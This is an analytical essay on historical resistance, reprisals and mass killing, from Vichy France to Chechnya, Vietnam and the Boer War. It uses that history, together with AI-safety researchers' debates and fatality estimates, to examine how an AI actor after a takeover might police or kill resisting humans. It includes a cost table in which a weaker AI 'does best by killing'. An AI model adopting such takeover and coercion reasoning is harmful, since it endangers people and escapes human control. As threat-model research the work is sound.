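Kydd and Walter also expect violence after concessions, but mainly around negotiations and elections, because they think extremists attack to destroy trust in a peace deal. Bueno de Mesquita expects a longer-lasting rise, because the balance of power inside the movement has changed. He found that between the Oslo accord in September 1993 and September 2000, Palestinian attackers killed an average of 4.6 people a month around major agreements and elections and 4.5 in other months. When he extended the period to the end of 2002, which takes in much of the second intifada, the averages were 5.1 and 10.2.

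This is evidence that something other than sabotage of the peace process drove much of the violence. The cause could have been the extremists' greater control, but it could also have been disappointment with the process or the collapse of negotiations in 2000.

*Moving Beyond Deterrence* reaches a more favourable conclusion about concessions. It uses data on the full range of Israeli actions towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004, and finds that conciliatory actions were generally associated with less terrorism, though this varied by period. Repressive actions were either unrelated to terrorism or associated with increases in it. The two findings are compatible because many conciliatory actions are much smaller than a deal that splits a movement. An AI actor that returned a power station or released prisoners might reduce support for attacks without leaving the remaining resistance controlled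 by its most violent members.

### Japan's surrender in 1945

Japan shows how much an existing authority can do to enforce peace on its own side. In August 1945 it still had millions of soldiers at home and across Asia, many of whom had never lost a battle. On 10 August, after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, the government offered to surrender if Emperor Hirohito kept his prerogatives. The Allies replied that his authority would be subject to their supreme commander, which implied that he would remain for the time being without guaranteeing his future.

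Hirohito decided to accept the Allied terms on 14 August and recorded a speech for the radio. That night Major Kenji Hatanaka and other officers tried to prevent the surrender. They killed the commander of the Imperial Guards division, forged orders in his name, occupied the palace grounds and searched unsuccessfully for the recording. The war minister, General Korechika Anami, did not support them. By morning General Shizuichi Tanaka, who commanded the army in eastern Japan, had persuaded the troops to withdraw. Hatanaka shot himself, and the speech was broadcast at noon. Hirohito then sent members of his family to commanders overseas to make sure they obeyed.

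Almost all Japanese soldiers obeyed the order to surrender in 1945. The occupying forces met no organised armed resistance and governed through the existing Japanese ministries. A few soldiers held out, including Hiroo Onoda, who did not believe the war had ended and stayed in the Philippine jungle until 1974, when his former commanding officer came to relieve him of his orders. In January 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, warned Washington that putting the emperor on trial might require a million troops. He wanted to keep the emperor on the throne, so he may have exaggerated.

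It is hard to say how much of this calm was due to Hirohito. In Germany the Allies dissolved the national government and ruled directly, and they met little armed resistance there either. People in both countries were exhausted and had suffered total defeat. But Allied armies had already overrun most of Germany when it surrendered, whereas Japan's forces could have fought on for months. Hirohito probably mattered most in the first few weeks, when officers with loyal troops and plenty of weapons had to decide whether to obey.

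Emperor Hirohito's orders to surrender in 1945 worked because soldiers already regarded his orders as binding. Even Major Kenji Hatanaka, who led a coup attempt to stop the surrender, claimed to be protecting the throne. No person or institution has comparable authority over humanity as a whole, so an AI actor would have to work through many governments, and some of them would have much less control over their officers.

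### Occupied France and the demarcation line

Wartime France allows a comparison of direct and indirect rule within one country. After the armistice of June 1940, German forces occupied the north and the Atlantic coast, while a French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain, based in Vichy, administered most of the rest. *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule* (Ferwerda and Miller, 2014) uses the line between the two zones as a natural experiment, because which side a municipality ended up on was locally arbitrary.

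Ferwerda and Miller use a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just on either side of a boundary. If the boundary's exact position was unrelated to people's willingness to resist, any sudden change in resistance there should be due to the change in who governed. They conclude that giving authority to the French lowered resistance. They attribute this to co-optation, in which political groups with a share of power had less reason to resist, while excluded groups resisted more.

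Matthew Kocher and Nuno Monteiro, who study the same occupation, disagree that the line was arbitrary. According to a summary of their research in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, resistance near the line was more frequent on the German side because of strategic railways rather than political rule. Railways carried German troops and supplies, so a municipality on the German side may have had more attacks because it had more railway targets.

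To test this, *Lines of Demarcation Appendix* (Kocher and Monteiro, 2016) separates municipalities with a double-track railway from those without one. The table gives the p-value for the difference between the two zones, which is the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance if the zones were the same. A difference is usually considered significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Municipalities | With double track | Without double track |
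|---|---|---|
| Within 20 km of the line | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Full sample | 0.39 | 0.08 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The railways appear to matter much more than the zones, since resistance was about three times as high in municipalities with a double track as in those without. But splitting the data makes a real effect harder to detect. Among the 1,187 municipalities without a double track in the full sample, average resistance still differed by nearly a third between the zones. Kocher and Monteiro therefore give good reason to doubt that Vichy rule caused the whole difference, but they do not show that it had no effect.

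The comparison also became less clear over time. German troops extended the occupation to the southern zone in November 1942, before the most intense period of resistance, and French officials had helped to administer the northern zone from the start. For much of the occupation, Germans were therefore present on both sides of the line, and the difference was in how much authority French officials had.

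An AI actor would face a similar problem judging whether its arrangements worked. It would probably keep direct control of its most valuable sites and leave quieter areas to human governments. The quieter areas would then have fewer attacks even if human rule made no difference.

### What an AI actor would need from a government

To enforce a settlement, a government would need loyal police, courts willing to convict popular saboteurs, and enough time in power to keep its promises. An opposition party could campaign against the settlement and win. Cancelling the election to prevent this would give the government's opponents a better argument for using force.

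A government can collaborate even when its population is patriotic. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* uses wartime France to show that nationalism can lead people to acquiesce in occupation or even support collaboration, depending on their other political goals. France was highly nationalistic, yet the Vichy government chose to work with Germany when it could have continued the war from abroad. Many people trusted Pétain because he had led the defence of Verdun in 1916, and in July 1940 parliament voted by 569 to 80 to give him full powers. Leaders who accepted an AI actor's terms might similarly claim to have saved their country from destruction.

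That kind of support can disappear if the outside power demands too much. In February 1943, under German pressure, Vichy introduced compulsory labour service for young men, many of whom it sent to work in Germany. Thousands went into hiding instead, and some joined the maquis, the rural resistance bands. The law helped Germany's war industry but made Vichy look like a German agency. An AI actor that asked a government to hand over farmland or move people away from a data centre could cause the same reaction, even if the settlement allowed it.

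Padró i Miquel and Yared's model shows how a government's loss of legitimacy can lead to further losses. A government that loses support suffers more political damage when it arrests popular resisters. In the earlier example with harsher interventions, if the cost of effort doubles from 1 to 2, the AI actor has to intervene after 84% of large attacks instead of 36%, and the country spends one month in 13 under intervention instead of one in 29. Civilians who suffer these interventions may blame their own government for failing to protect them, which makes its next arrests even more politically damaging.

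Padró i Miquel and Yared see signs of this in the Palestinian territories. Support for the peace process there fell from 77.9% in December 1995 to 44.1% four years later, as Israeli settlements grew and people came to see the Palestinian Authority as corrupt. The Authority found it harder to crack down on Hamas, while Israeli interventions became more severe. Their model is consistent with this pattern but, as they acknowledge, does not show that Israel's use of force was the best response.

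A government's enforcers may also change sides. French police rounded up thousands of Jews in Paris in July 1942. In August 1944, as Allied armies approached, the Paris police went on strike and then joined the uprising against the Germans. By then they had good reason to think Germany would lose. Police officers would have less reason to defect if an AI actor's position looked secure, but even a rumour that the AI actor was losing control might make many of them reconsider.

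A collaborating government could protect its legitimacy by winning visible concessions and publicly refusing some of the AI actor's demands. It could also share power with parties that opposed the settlement, which might reduce resistance if Ferwerda and Miller are right about co-optation. But those parties would gain access to police files and informants' names. The AI actor would also have to decide whether a minister who blocked an arrest was trying to keep public support or helping the saboteurs.

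## When resistance led human powers to punish or kill civilians

If a local government cannot or will not stop attacks, a stronger power may target the population the attackers live among. Governments fighting guerrillas have often done this, even when they intended to keep ruling the people they attacked.

### Why guerrilla wars are dangerous for civilians

A conventional army wears uniforms and brings its own supplies, so an enemy can fight it without attacking villages. Guerrillas depend on civilians for food, recruits and information, and between attacks they look like civilians. Mao Zedong compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea they swim in. An army that cannot catch the guerrillas may try to cut off their support by killing civilians, driving them out or destroying what they live on.

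Suppose an army kills or captures 5% of a 1,000-strong guerrilla force each month, and the guerrillas replace their losses by recruiting 50 people a month from nearby villages. The force stays the same size, and the war can go on indefinitely. If the army empties the villages and recruitment stops, the force halves in about 14 months. But if the army only burns some houses, and angry survivors double recruitment to 100 a month, the force grows towards 2,000. Attacking civilians can therefore weaken the guerrillas if it leaves people unable to support them, but strengthen them if it only makes people more willing to help.

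Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, tested the idea that mass killing is often a calculated way to defeat guerrillas. They used data on 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, and defined mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had strong active support from local people or posed a major military threat to the regime.

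On this account, a government has little reason to kill civilians when the guerrillas are a small band with little popular help, because the killings would hardly weaken them. The danger to civilians grows as a rebellion becomes popular and starts to win. But massacres can also drive people to support the guerrillas, which could explain some of the correlation between popular support and mass killing.

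### Selective and indiscriminate violence

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguishes two kinds of violence against civilians. Selective violence targets people who are individually suspected of helping the enemy. Indiscriminate violence targets people because of where they live or which group they belong to. Selective violence can still kill innocent people, for example when a neighbour makes a false accusation.

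Kalyvas (2006) argues in *A Logic of Indiscriminate Violence* that the choice between punishing individuals and punishing whole communities depends heavily on information. An army usually learns who is helping the guerrillas from other civilians, who will talk only if the army controls the area well enough to protect them afterwards. The army therefore knows least about the places where the guerrillas are strongest. Guerrillas usually know the villages better and can be more selective, but they also attack whole communities when they lack information, as they have done in cities and in villages that formed government militias.

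The following example shows why information matters for deterrence. In a village of 1,000 adults, 50 help the guerrillas. The last column gives the difference between a helper's risk of punishment and everyone else's.

| The army's information | Helpers it punishes | Others it punishes | Extra risk from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 58 points |
| Poor | 15 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 10 points |
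| None | 10 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 0 points |
| None, and guerrillas hide their helpers | 5 of 50 | 190 of 950 | −10 points |

The army punishes 49 people when it has good information and four times as many when it has none, but only in the first case does it give everyone a strong reason not to help the guerrillas. If the guerrillas can protect their helpers, joining them is the safer choice. Kalyvas notes that some insurgents have ambushed soldiers near villages to provoke reprisals, because reprisals bring in recruits.

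Armies that punish whole villages may hope people will restrain their neighbours. In March 1944 the German occupiers of Greece announced that after any sabotage they would hang three residents of the nearest village, unless someone arrested the saboteurs within 48 hours or the villagers could prove they had actively discouraged the attack. The Germans were telling Greeks that to protect themselves, they had to report any plans they heard of. But a villager who also feared the guerrillas might be safer saying nothing, and someone whose house the Germans had already burned had little left to protect. Kalyvas considers Nazi reprisals in occupied Europe a complete failure that drove people into the resistance.

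Kalyvas considers several reasons why armies keep using indiscriminate violence even though it so often backfires. They include ignorance of the consequences and the way armies are organised, but he puts most weight on how few resources it takes. Shelling a village takes a few guns and a few hours, while finding the guilty takes informants, police and a permanent garrison. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, he expects indiscriminate violence mainly where information and resources are scarce or where one side is far stronger than the other, and finds that most parties eventually become more selective.

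His theory applies only when at least one side wants to control the population it attacks, so it excludes campaigns to exterminate or expel a group. Making enemies of civilians hurts an army that wants them to obey and pay taxes, but it may not matter to one that wants the land empty.

### Russian shelling in Chechnya

Most evidence that reprisals backfire comes from individual histories, which can mislead. In 1941, German soldiers razed the Russian village of Liakhovo after partisans attacked a convoy. The number of partisan bands in the area then rose from 39 to 74 because the Germans had made it too dangerous to gather in large groups, so the existing bands split in half. The increase could be mistaken for a surge of resistance.

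The Liakhovo example comes from *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009), which looks for more reliable evidence in Chechnya. Between June 2000 and December 2005, Russian artillery fired on populated places from two bases. Most of the fire was "harassment and interdiction", a standard practice of shelling at random times to make movement dangerous for rebels. Much of the rest came from accidents or drunken soldiers. Of the 147 settlements within range, the guns hit 73 and never hit the other 74. Population, altitude and poverty were each not much better than chance at predicting which settlements they hit.

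Lyall matched each of 159 artillery strikes with a similar settlement that was not shelled, taking into account earlier rebel attacks and Russian sweeps. He then compared the number of rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after the strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in shelled settlements and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The fall was therefore 0.51 attacks larger in shelled settlements, or 24% of the original level.

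Lyall found no significant difference between the neighbours of shelled and unshelled settlements, so rebels do not appear to have simply moved their attacks nearby. Deadlier strikes did not provoke more retaliation either. He suggests that villagers blamed the rebels for the shelling and pressed them to stop attacking. This explanation is a little hard to reconcile with random shelling, because expelling the rebels would not have made a village safer. Villagers may not have known that the shelling was random, or the rebels may have stopped for their own reasons.

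The strikes killed at least 265 people. Lyall estimates that the fall in attacks saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and members of allied militias. He calls such shelling morally abhorrent and notes that he could not compare it with attempts to win people over, which might have reduced attacks more. His results also cover only the three months after each strike.

### American bombing in Vietnam

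Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) came to the opposite conclusion in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*. Their data covered more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets from July to December 1969. American advisers regularly answered detailed questions about each hamlet, and the military used the answers to rate control of the hamlet, from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The researchers combined these ratings with records of air strikes within two kilometres of each hamlet.

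Of the hamlets under full insurgent control in July, 74% of those with a strike nearby in September were still under full insurgent control in December, compared with 51% of those without one. Hamlets that were not under full insurgent control in July also tended to move towards the Viet Cong after bombing.

American aircraft mostly bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong, which makes it hard to tell whether bombing increased insurgent control. Hamlets under full insurgent control had about ten times as many strikes as those under full government control. Kocher and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect in two ways. First, they matched bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that had similar populations, wealth, terrain and earlier levels of control. In this comparison, bombing made a contested hamlet about 8 percentage points more likely to be under moderate insurgent control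 by December.

Their other method used control in July and August to predict bombing in September, while holding September's level of control constant. They again found that bombing helped the Viet Cong. This method works only if control in July and August affected December's result solely through bombing. The assumption would fail if, for example, a long history of Viet Cong control made a hamlet likely to return to it whatever the Americans did.

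The economists Dell and Querubin avoided much of this problem by using the way the United States chose its bombing targets. An algorithm gave places security scores and then rounded them, so two places with almost identical scores could fall on different sides of a threshold and have different chances of being bombed. Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. They also compared neighbouring military regions and found that a strategy of overwhelming firepower probably led to more insurgent attacks than one that tried harder to win people's support.

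### Why the results might differ

| | Chechnya | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Lyall | Kocher and colleagues |
| Places compared | 147 settlements | More than 10,000 hamlets |
| Period | 2000–2005 | July–December 1969 |
| Type of attack | Artillery, mostly at random | Air strikes, mostly on insurgent areas |
| Outcome | Rebel attacks | Who controlled the hamlet |
| Time after the attack | 90 days | About three months |
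| Result | 24% fewer attacks | More insurgent control |

Kocher and colleagues suggest that the findings may differ partly because the studies measure different outcomes. Guerrillas who completely control a village have nobody there to attack, so a fall in attacks may mean that they are winning. That seems unlikely in Chechnya, where the number of active rebels fell from more than 10,000 to fewer than 1,000 during the war. The choice of outcome also wouldn't explain why Dell and Querubin found more military activity after bombing in Vietnam.

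How the rebels were organised probably mattered more. Chechen rebels mostly fought in groups of 10 to 25 based in particular villages, so their neighbours could put pressure on them. The Viet Cong were a disciplined national organisation with supplies and reinforcements from elsewhere. One family could not protect itself by refusing to help them, and even a united village would have struggled to make them leave.

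The violence in Vietnam was also on a far larger scale. In January 1969 alone, about 23% of South Vietnam's people lived within three kilometres of an air strike. Some American officers welcomed the effect on villages. One general told the journalist R. W. Apple that bombing villages would send the peasants to refugee camps and leave the guerrillas with nowhere to live. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, this was an attempt to cut recruitment to zero. But most hamlets remained inhabited, and in the second half of 1969 the bombing seems to have made hamlets harder to govern.

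### Killing people whose labour is not needed

Besides fighting guerrillas, rulers may attack a population to avoid sharing the country's wealth with a rival group. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) model this motive in *Strategic Mass Killings*. In their model, mass killing is most likely in polarised countries with large incomes from natural resources, institutions that limit how unequally rulers can share those incomes, and low labour productivity.

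A simplified version shows how most of these conditions fit together. A country of N people earns R from its oil, whoever lives there. Institutions oblige the rulers to give each member of the rival group a fraction λ of an equal share of this income. The rulers gain t from each member's work, through taxes or trade, and killing each person costs them k, including losses in fighting and any foreign sanctions. They would profit from killing if

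λR/N > t + k.

Suppose an equal share of the oil income is 10 and λ is 0.8, so that each member of the rival group receives 8. If t is 6 and k is 4, the rulers would lose 10 and gain 8 by killing a member. If oil income rises by half, they would gain 12, and killing becomes profitable. If the group's work also becomes more valuable, so that t rises to 9, the rulers would lose 13, and killing becomes unprofitable again.

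A high λ normally protects the weaker group, but in this calculation it also increases what the rulers could gain by eliminating it. If the rulers could keep all the oil money without killing anyone, λ would be zero and they would not have this motive to kill, so the group would be poor but safer.

Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on data about countries and individual ethnic groups, and the results supported the predicted role of oil, gas and diamonds. However, these results do not show that rulers reason as the model assumes. Oil can also pay for an army, free a government from depending on taxpayers and give rebels something to fight over, so guerrilla threats might explain some of the same killings.

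The two accounts differ on the purpose of mass killing. Valentino and colleagues see it as a way to win guerrilla wars. A working paper by Morelli, Rohner and Esteban (2015), also called *Strategic Mass Killings*, counts about fifty episodes of large-scale killing and forced displacement since the Second World War, and describes them as usually "meticulously planned and independent of military goals". Surrender should remove the reason for killing if the aim is to win a war, but it may only make the killing easier if the aim is to take a group's share of the wealth. People who expect the winners to kill them also have a reason to fight harder, even with little chance of success.

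Both motives may have been present in colonial wars, in which the stronger side often wanted land as well as obedience. *Civilized Barbarism*, an article in the journal *International Organization*, examines 193 such wars fought between 1816 and 2003. One of its aims was to test whether settlers made the violence worse by hardening racial attitudes and competing with local people for land and work.

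### The South African War, 1899–1902

In the South African War, a formal defeat was followed by a long guerrilla campaign by people who would not accept it. Britain went to war in October 1899 with two republics ruled by Boers, the descendants of mainly Dutch settlers. British troops captured both capitals by June 1900, and Britain soon annexed the two countries. Paul Kruger, president of one of them, the Transvaal, left for Europe. Britain had won by the usual standards of war between states.

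Thousands of Boers surrendered and swore to remain neutral, but others formed mounted bands that attacked railways and British columns. The bands got food, horses and information from Boer farms. The British commander, Lord Roberts, responded by burning farms near the sites of attacks. His successor, Lord Kitchener, extended this into a systematic campaign that destroyed around 30,000 farmhouses, along with crops and livestock. His troops also built thousands of small forts linked by barbed wire to stop the bands from moving freely.

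The burning at first produced some of the effects that Kalyvas describes. Men who had surrendered sometimes lost their farms anyway, either to British columns or to other Boers who punished them for giving up. Neutrality had not protected these men, and a number of them went back to fighting.

The army moved civilians from the emptied countryside into camps. Some came for protection because the men in their families had surrendered, but soldiers brought many others by force. For a time, families of men who were still fighting received smaller rations. The camps were overcrowded and short of food and clean water, and measles, typhoid and other diseases spread quickly. About 28,000 Boers died, most of them children. In separate camps for Black people, many of them workers and tenants from Boer farms, officials recorded more than 14,000 deaths, though the real number was probably above 20,000.

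Most of these people died of disease, and historians generally attribute their deaths to neglect and bad planning rather than an intent to kill. The camps may therefore fall outside a strict definition of mass killing. But British commanders chose to destroy homes and food supplies, and kept doing so after the danger was clear. Conditions for the Boers improved only after the campaigner Emily Hobhouse publicised them in Britain and civilian officials took over the camps. The camps for Black people received much less attention.

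*Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* uses the Boer War to examine when indiscriminate violence can defeat guerrillas. Unlike the Viet Cong, the Boer fighters had no neighbouring ally to supply them, and they drew on a population small enough for Britain to confine much of it. Emptying the farms deprived the fighters of food and shelter even if the Boers in the camps still supported them, so the policy did not depend on frightening civilians into changing sides.

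By 1902 Boer society had split. More than 5,000 Boers were serving with the British, some as scouts who knew the country and how the Boer bands operated. The roughly 20,000 still fighting the British called themselves *bittereinders* because they meant to continue to the bitter end. They despised the men who had joined the British, and their leaders feared that if the fighting went on, these men would have the most influence after the war.

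In May 1902, sixty delegates from the Boer forces met at Vereeniging to consider British terms. They discussed the deaths in the concentration camps, the shortage of food and horses, and the danger to families still living in the open, whom Kitchener had told his columns to stop bringing to the camps. They also feared attacks by armed Black communities. The delegates accepted the terms by 54 votes to 6, and almost all the fighters gave up their weapons. Their commanders had enough authority to make the peace hold, although British law no longer recognized the states they served.

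The war cost Britain more than £200 million. The Boers lost their independence but received £3 million for rebuilding and a promise of eventual self-government, and five years after the peace their general Louis Botha was prime minister of the Transvaal. Botha had rejected broadly similar terms from Kitchener in March 1901, and most of the deaths in the camps came after that.

Part of the agreement harmed Black South Africans, who had no representative at the talks. Britain promised not to decide whether they could vote in the former republics until the white population had self-government, which in practice denied them the vote.

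Britain had little to gain by killing the Boers once they stopped fighting. The Transvaal's wealth came from gold, and Britain could control the mines without eliminating the Boers. It also expected to govern them afterwards and needed their cooperation to do so cheaply. A need for Boer labour does not easily explain British restraint, because the mines relied far more on Black workers and white immigrants than on Boer farmers.

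### Resistance without mass killing

Looking only at wars with mass killing would make resistance seem more dangerous than it is. *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) examined 308 campaigns between 1955 and 2013 that tried to overthrow a government, secede or expel a foreign power. It counted a mass killing if government-led forces intentionally killed at least 1,000 civilians in one sustained event, whereas Valentino and colleagues used a threshold of 50,000.

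| Type of uprising | Number | With mass killing | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 135 | 92 | 68 |
| Mainly nonviolent | 173 | 40 | 23 |
| All | 308 | 132 | 43 |

Of the 132 uprisings that met with mass killing, 92 (70%) were violent, but nearly a third of violent uprisings did not meet with mass killing. Perkoski and Chenoweth found that mass killing was more likely when foreign states gave the rebels material aid, and that nonviolent uprisings were safest when they had no such aid and some government forces defected.

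Movements may take up arms because a government is already killing protesters, and may remain peaceful where they expect the government to hold back. The difference between 68% and 23% therefore probably overstates what a movement could gain by giving up violence. The data also leave out countries with no uprising, so they cannot show how much resistance of any kind adds to the risk.

The evidence is also incomplete. In *The Urban Bias in Research on Civil Wars*, Kalyvas (2004) criticises Valentino's book *Final Solutions* and similar studies for relying on histories written mainly from cities, although most civil wars take place in the countryside. During his research in Greece, he found massacres that no published history had recorded. Some campaigns that look relatively restrained in the data may just have had fewer witnesses.

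Governments have also killed millions of people who were hardly resisting. Valentino's book treats killing in guerrilla wars as one of three types of mass killing, alongside communist and ethnic mass killing. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians after it had won the civil war. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews, who posed no military threat. Most Jewish uprisings, such as the one in the Warsaw ghetto in 1943, began after the killing was far advanced.

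Perkoski and Chenoweth give two reasons why nonviolent resistance might still reduce the danger. Leaders who do not fear for their lives have less reason to hold on to power by any means, and soldiers may refuse to kill unarmed people. In October 2000, crowds stormed the parliament in Belgrade after President Slobodan Milošević tried to stay in office despite losing an election. Most of the police did not use serious violence against them, Milošević had no other force he could count on to fire on the crowd, and he resigned the next day.

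## Whether AI actors would ignore, police or kill resisting humans

Human rulers facing a rebellion usually need living subjects to work and pay taxes, and soldiers who will obey an order to fire. An AI actor with its own factories and robots might need neither, so evidence on mass killing in human wars can't settle how it would treat people who attacked it. Researchers have debated this question, mostly in essays and online discussions.

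### The exchange between Soares, Christiano and Shulman

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), he argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them for the energy and matter in the biosphere, or as a side effect of using up the Sun's light.

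Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to fight the first. The AI could try to prevent this by monitoring everyone, but he thinks killing everyone would be much easier than building a monitoring system that worked while people were trying to defeat it. MIRI's *The Problem* also argues that an AI with an easy way to eliminate all its rivals permanently would probably use it.

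Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that billions of deaths were plausible after an AI takeover, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He also thought Soares should compare quantities. He guessed that killing humans would gain a very powerful AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He estimated that a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans. With so little at stake for the AI, he argued, even a slight preference for or against human survival would decide whether humans survived.

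Christiano was more worried about weak AI systems. They might threaten humans to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or they might have no reliable way to stop humans from interfering except by killing them. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was a war between AI systems.

Soares answered that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believed. They therefore disagree partly about how long AI systems would stay weak enough for humans to threaten them. Soares also said his post was only about an AI with no concern at all for humans, and that whether an AI would care slightly about them was a separate question.

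Carl Shulman, a researcher who agreed with most of Christiano's reply, argued that an AI society would have the resources to monitor every human with several superintelligent AI police. The police would need little energy compared with the humans' own bodies, and could also run the humans' housing and infrastructure.

Whether an AI actor could police every human depends heavily on how much energy it controls. A human body uses about 100 watts. As a rough estimate, if each of 8 billion people had three AI police, each using as much power as a human body, the police would need 2,400 gigawatts. That is about two-thirds of the electricity the world now generates, so an AI actor that relied on today's power stations could not spare that much. An AI actor that captured all the Sun's output would need about six parts in a million billion of it for the same police.

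At that level of power, resistance would hardly affect the AI actor's calculations. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would use around 70,000 times as much energy as the police would. People might still die because the AI actor wanted the sunlight or the planet, but they would die whether or not they had resisted.

### Barnett's argument about harmless humans

Matthew Barnett argues that if AIs could easily defeat humans, humans would pose no threat to them, so there would be almost no point in killing them. Soares thinks this same weakness would doom humans. Barnett compares the idea that AIs would kill humans because they are a threat to the claim that Jeff Bezos has a reason to steal from a minimum-wage worker because the worker threatens his power.

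Barnett imagines a world where many AIs compete and trade under a system of laws. They could become far richer than humans by selling their labour, without the risks of a violent takeover. They would also have a reason to respect human property. People don't usually seize the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because they would wonder who was next. AIs might hold back for a similar reason, since they might expect newer models to make them obsolete one day.

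Barnett's critics replied that AIs able to take over together could agree to share everything among themselves and leave humans out. Humans would eventually have nothing to trade, and the materials in their cities might be worth more to the AIs than their labour. Barnett answered that humans could live on income from capital and pensions, as retired people do now, and that AIs would support the laws protecting this income because the same laws protected them.

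The argument is strongest for people who leave the AIs alone. One participant in the discussion, who disagreed with Barnett on other points, saw no strong reason for AIs to go out of their way to kill humans who did not resist at all. Saboteurs and holdout states, however, are trying to pose a threat, so Barnett's reasoning applies to them only if they fail so completely that the AIs don't need to respond. For it to apply to neighbours who don't resist, the AIs must be able to tell them apart from those who do.

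### How many people might die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill around 50% of living people in expectation (averaged over all possible outcomes), with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, other than through payments or deals with humans that the AIs largely keep, so his figures describe what might happen without a settlement.

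| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AIs | About 30% of people in expectation | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people in expectation, if industry has not already caused extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
| AIs that actively want to kill or alter people | An 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| All causes | About 50% of people in expectation | About 25% |

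Deaths from the takeover itself are the most relevant to resistance. They include people whom AIs kill to seize or keep power, and people who die in failed attempts. Greenblatt says almost nobody or most of humanity could die this way. He expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because they would be less sure of winning without killing people.

He also gave reasons why an AI might hold back. Sparing people might help it keep human allies for a while. Killing large numbers early could provoke a stronger response, and the AI might gain more by quietly building up its power. He found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Commenters objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI might not.

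Greenblatt called the notes low-effort and speculative. In a later comment, he put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something as bad as death to them, at perhaps 35%, which was higher than his earlier estimate. He kept his estimate for something effectively like extinction at around 25%.

John-Clark Levin argued in 2026 that the results would be more extreme, with either few deaths or almost total extinction. His main reason is that humans would fight back if an AI's factories began to make the Earth uninhabitable. They would either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them.

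Levin adds that human defences tend to work until they suddenly collapse. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but once it loses, the enemy can kill them quickly. He compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board. He thinks an AI would likewise kill about half of humanity only if its power and intentions fell in a narrow range. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh downsides rationally, since current systems sometimes misbehave in erratic or openly malicious ways.

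Most of Levin's percentages are not conditional on a takeover. Over all the futures he considers, he gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that humans either go extinct or survive only as a tiny fraction in zoo-like conditions. Only his estimate of expected deaths, about 89%, is conditional on a takeover, so it is the one comparable to Greenblatt's 50%.

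Levin does not give a probability of takeover, but his 89% can be reproduced by assuming that takeover happens in exactly the 37% of futures where more than 1% of people die, and that the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average. Expected deaths after a takeover are then (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37, or 89%. This calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If those made up 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points, expected deaths would be 0.33 / 0.47, or 70%. Much of his disagreement with Greenblatt could therefore come from how often they think an AI could seize power without killing many people.

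The comparison with airliners is weak in one respect, because an AI actor could choose to stop killing when resistance stopped, whereas nobody chooses how many passengers a crash kills. Britain, for example, made peace with the Boers after a brutal campaign because it had got what it wanted. An AI actor might also lack the means to kill everyone. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, which would put an AI that provoked one in Levin's middle group. But Levin's point about collapsing defences is a good reason not to assume that a limited campaign would stay limited.

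### Comparing the costs of three responses

The following example uses invented figures to compare an AI actor's options over one century. Each figure is a share of the AI actor's total resources. If it ignores attacks, it accepts the damage. If it polices resisting humans, it uses resources for surveillance and arrests and still suffers any damage it fails to prevent. If it kills them, it uses resources for weapons and fighting and also loses whatever value it places on living humans.

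| | Weaker AI actor | Stronger AI actor |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring attacks | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| Policing humans | 0.15 | 0.00005 |
| Killing: resources used | 0.05 | 0.00001 |
| Killing: lost value of living humans | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| Killing: total | 0.13 | 0.00101 |

The weaker AI actor does best by killing, at 0.13, although it values living humans far more than the stronger one does. The stronger AI actor does best by policing, because killing would lose it about 20 times as much as policing would. This fits Christiano's view that weak AIs are dangerous because humans can seriously hurt them, while very strong AIs have little reason to kill humans.

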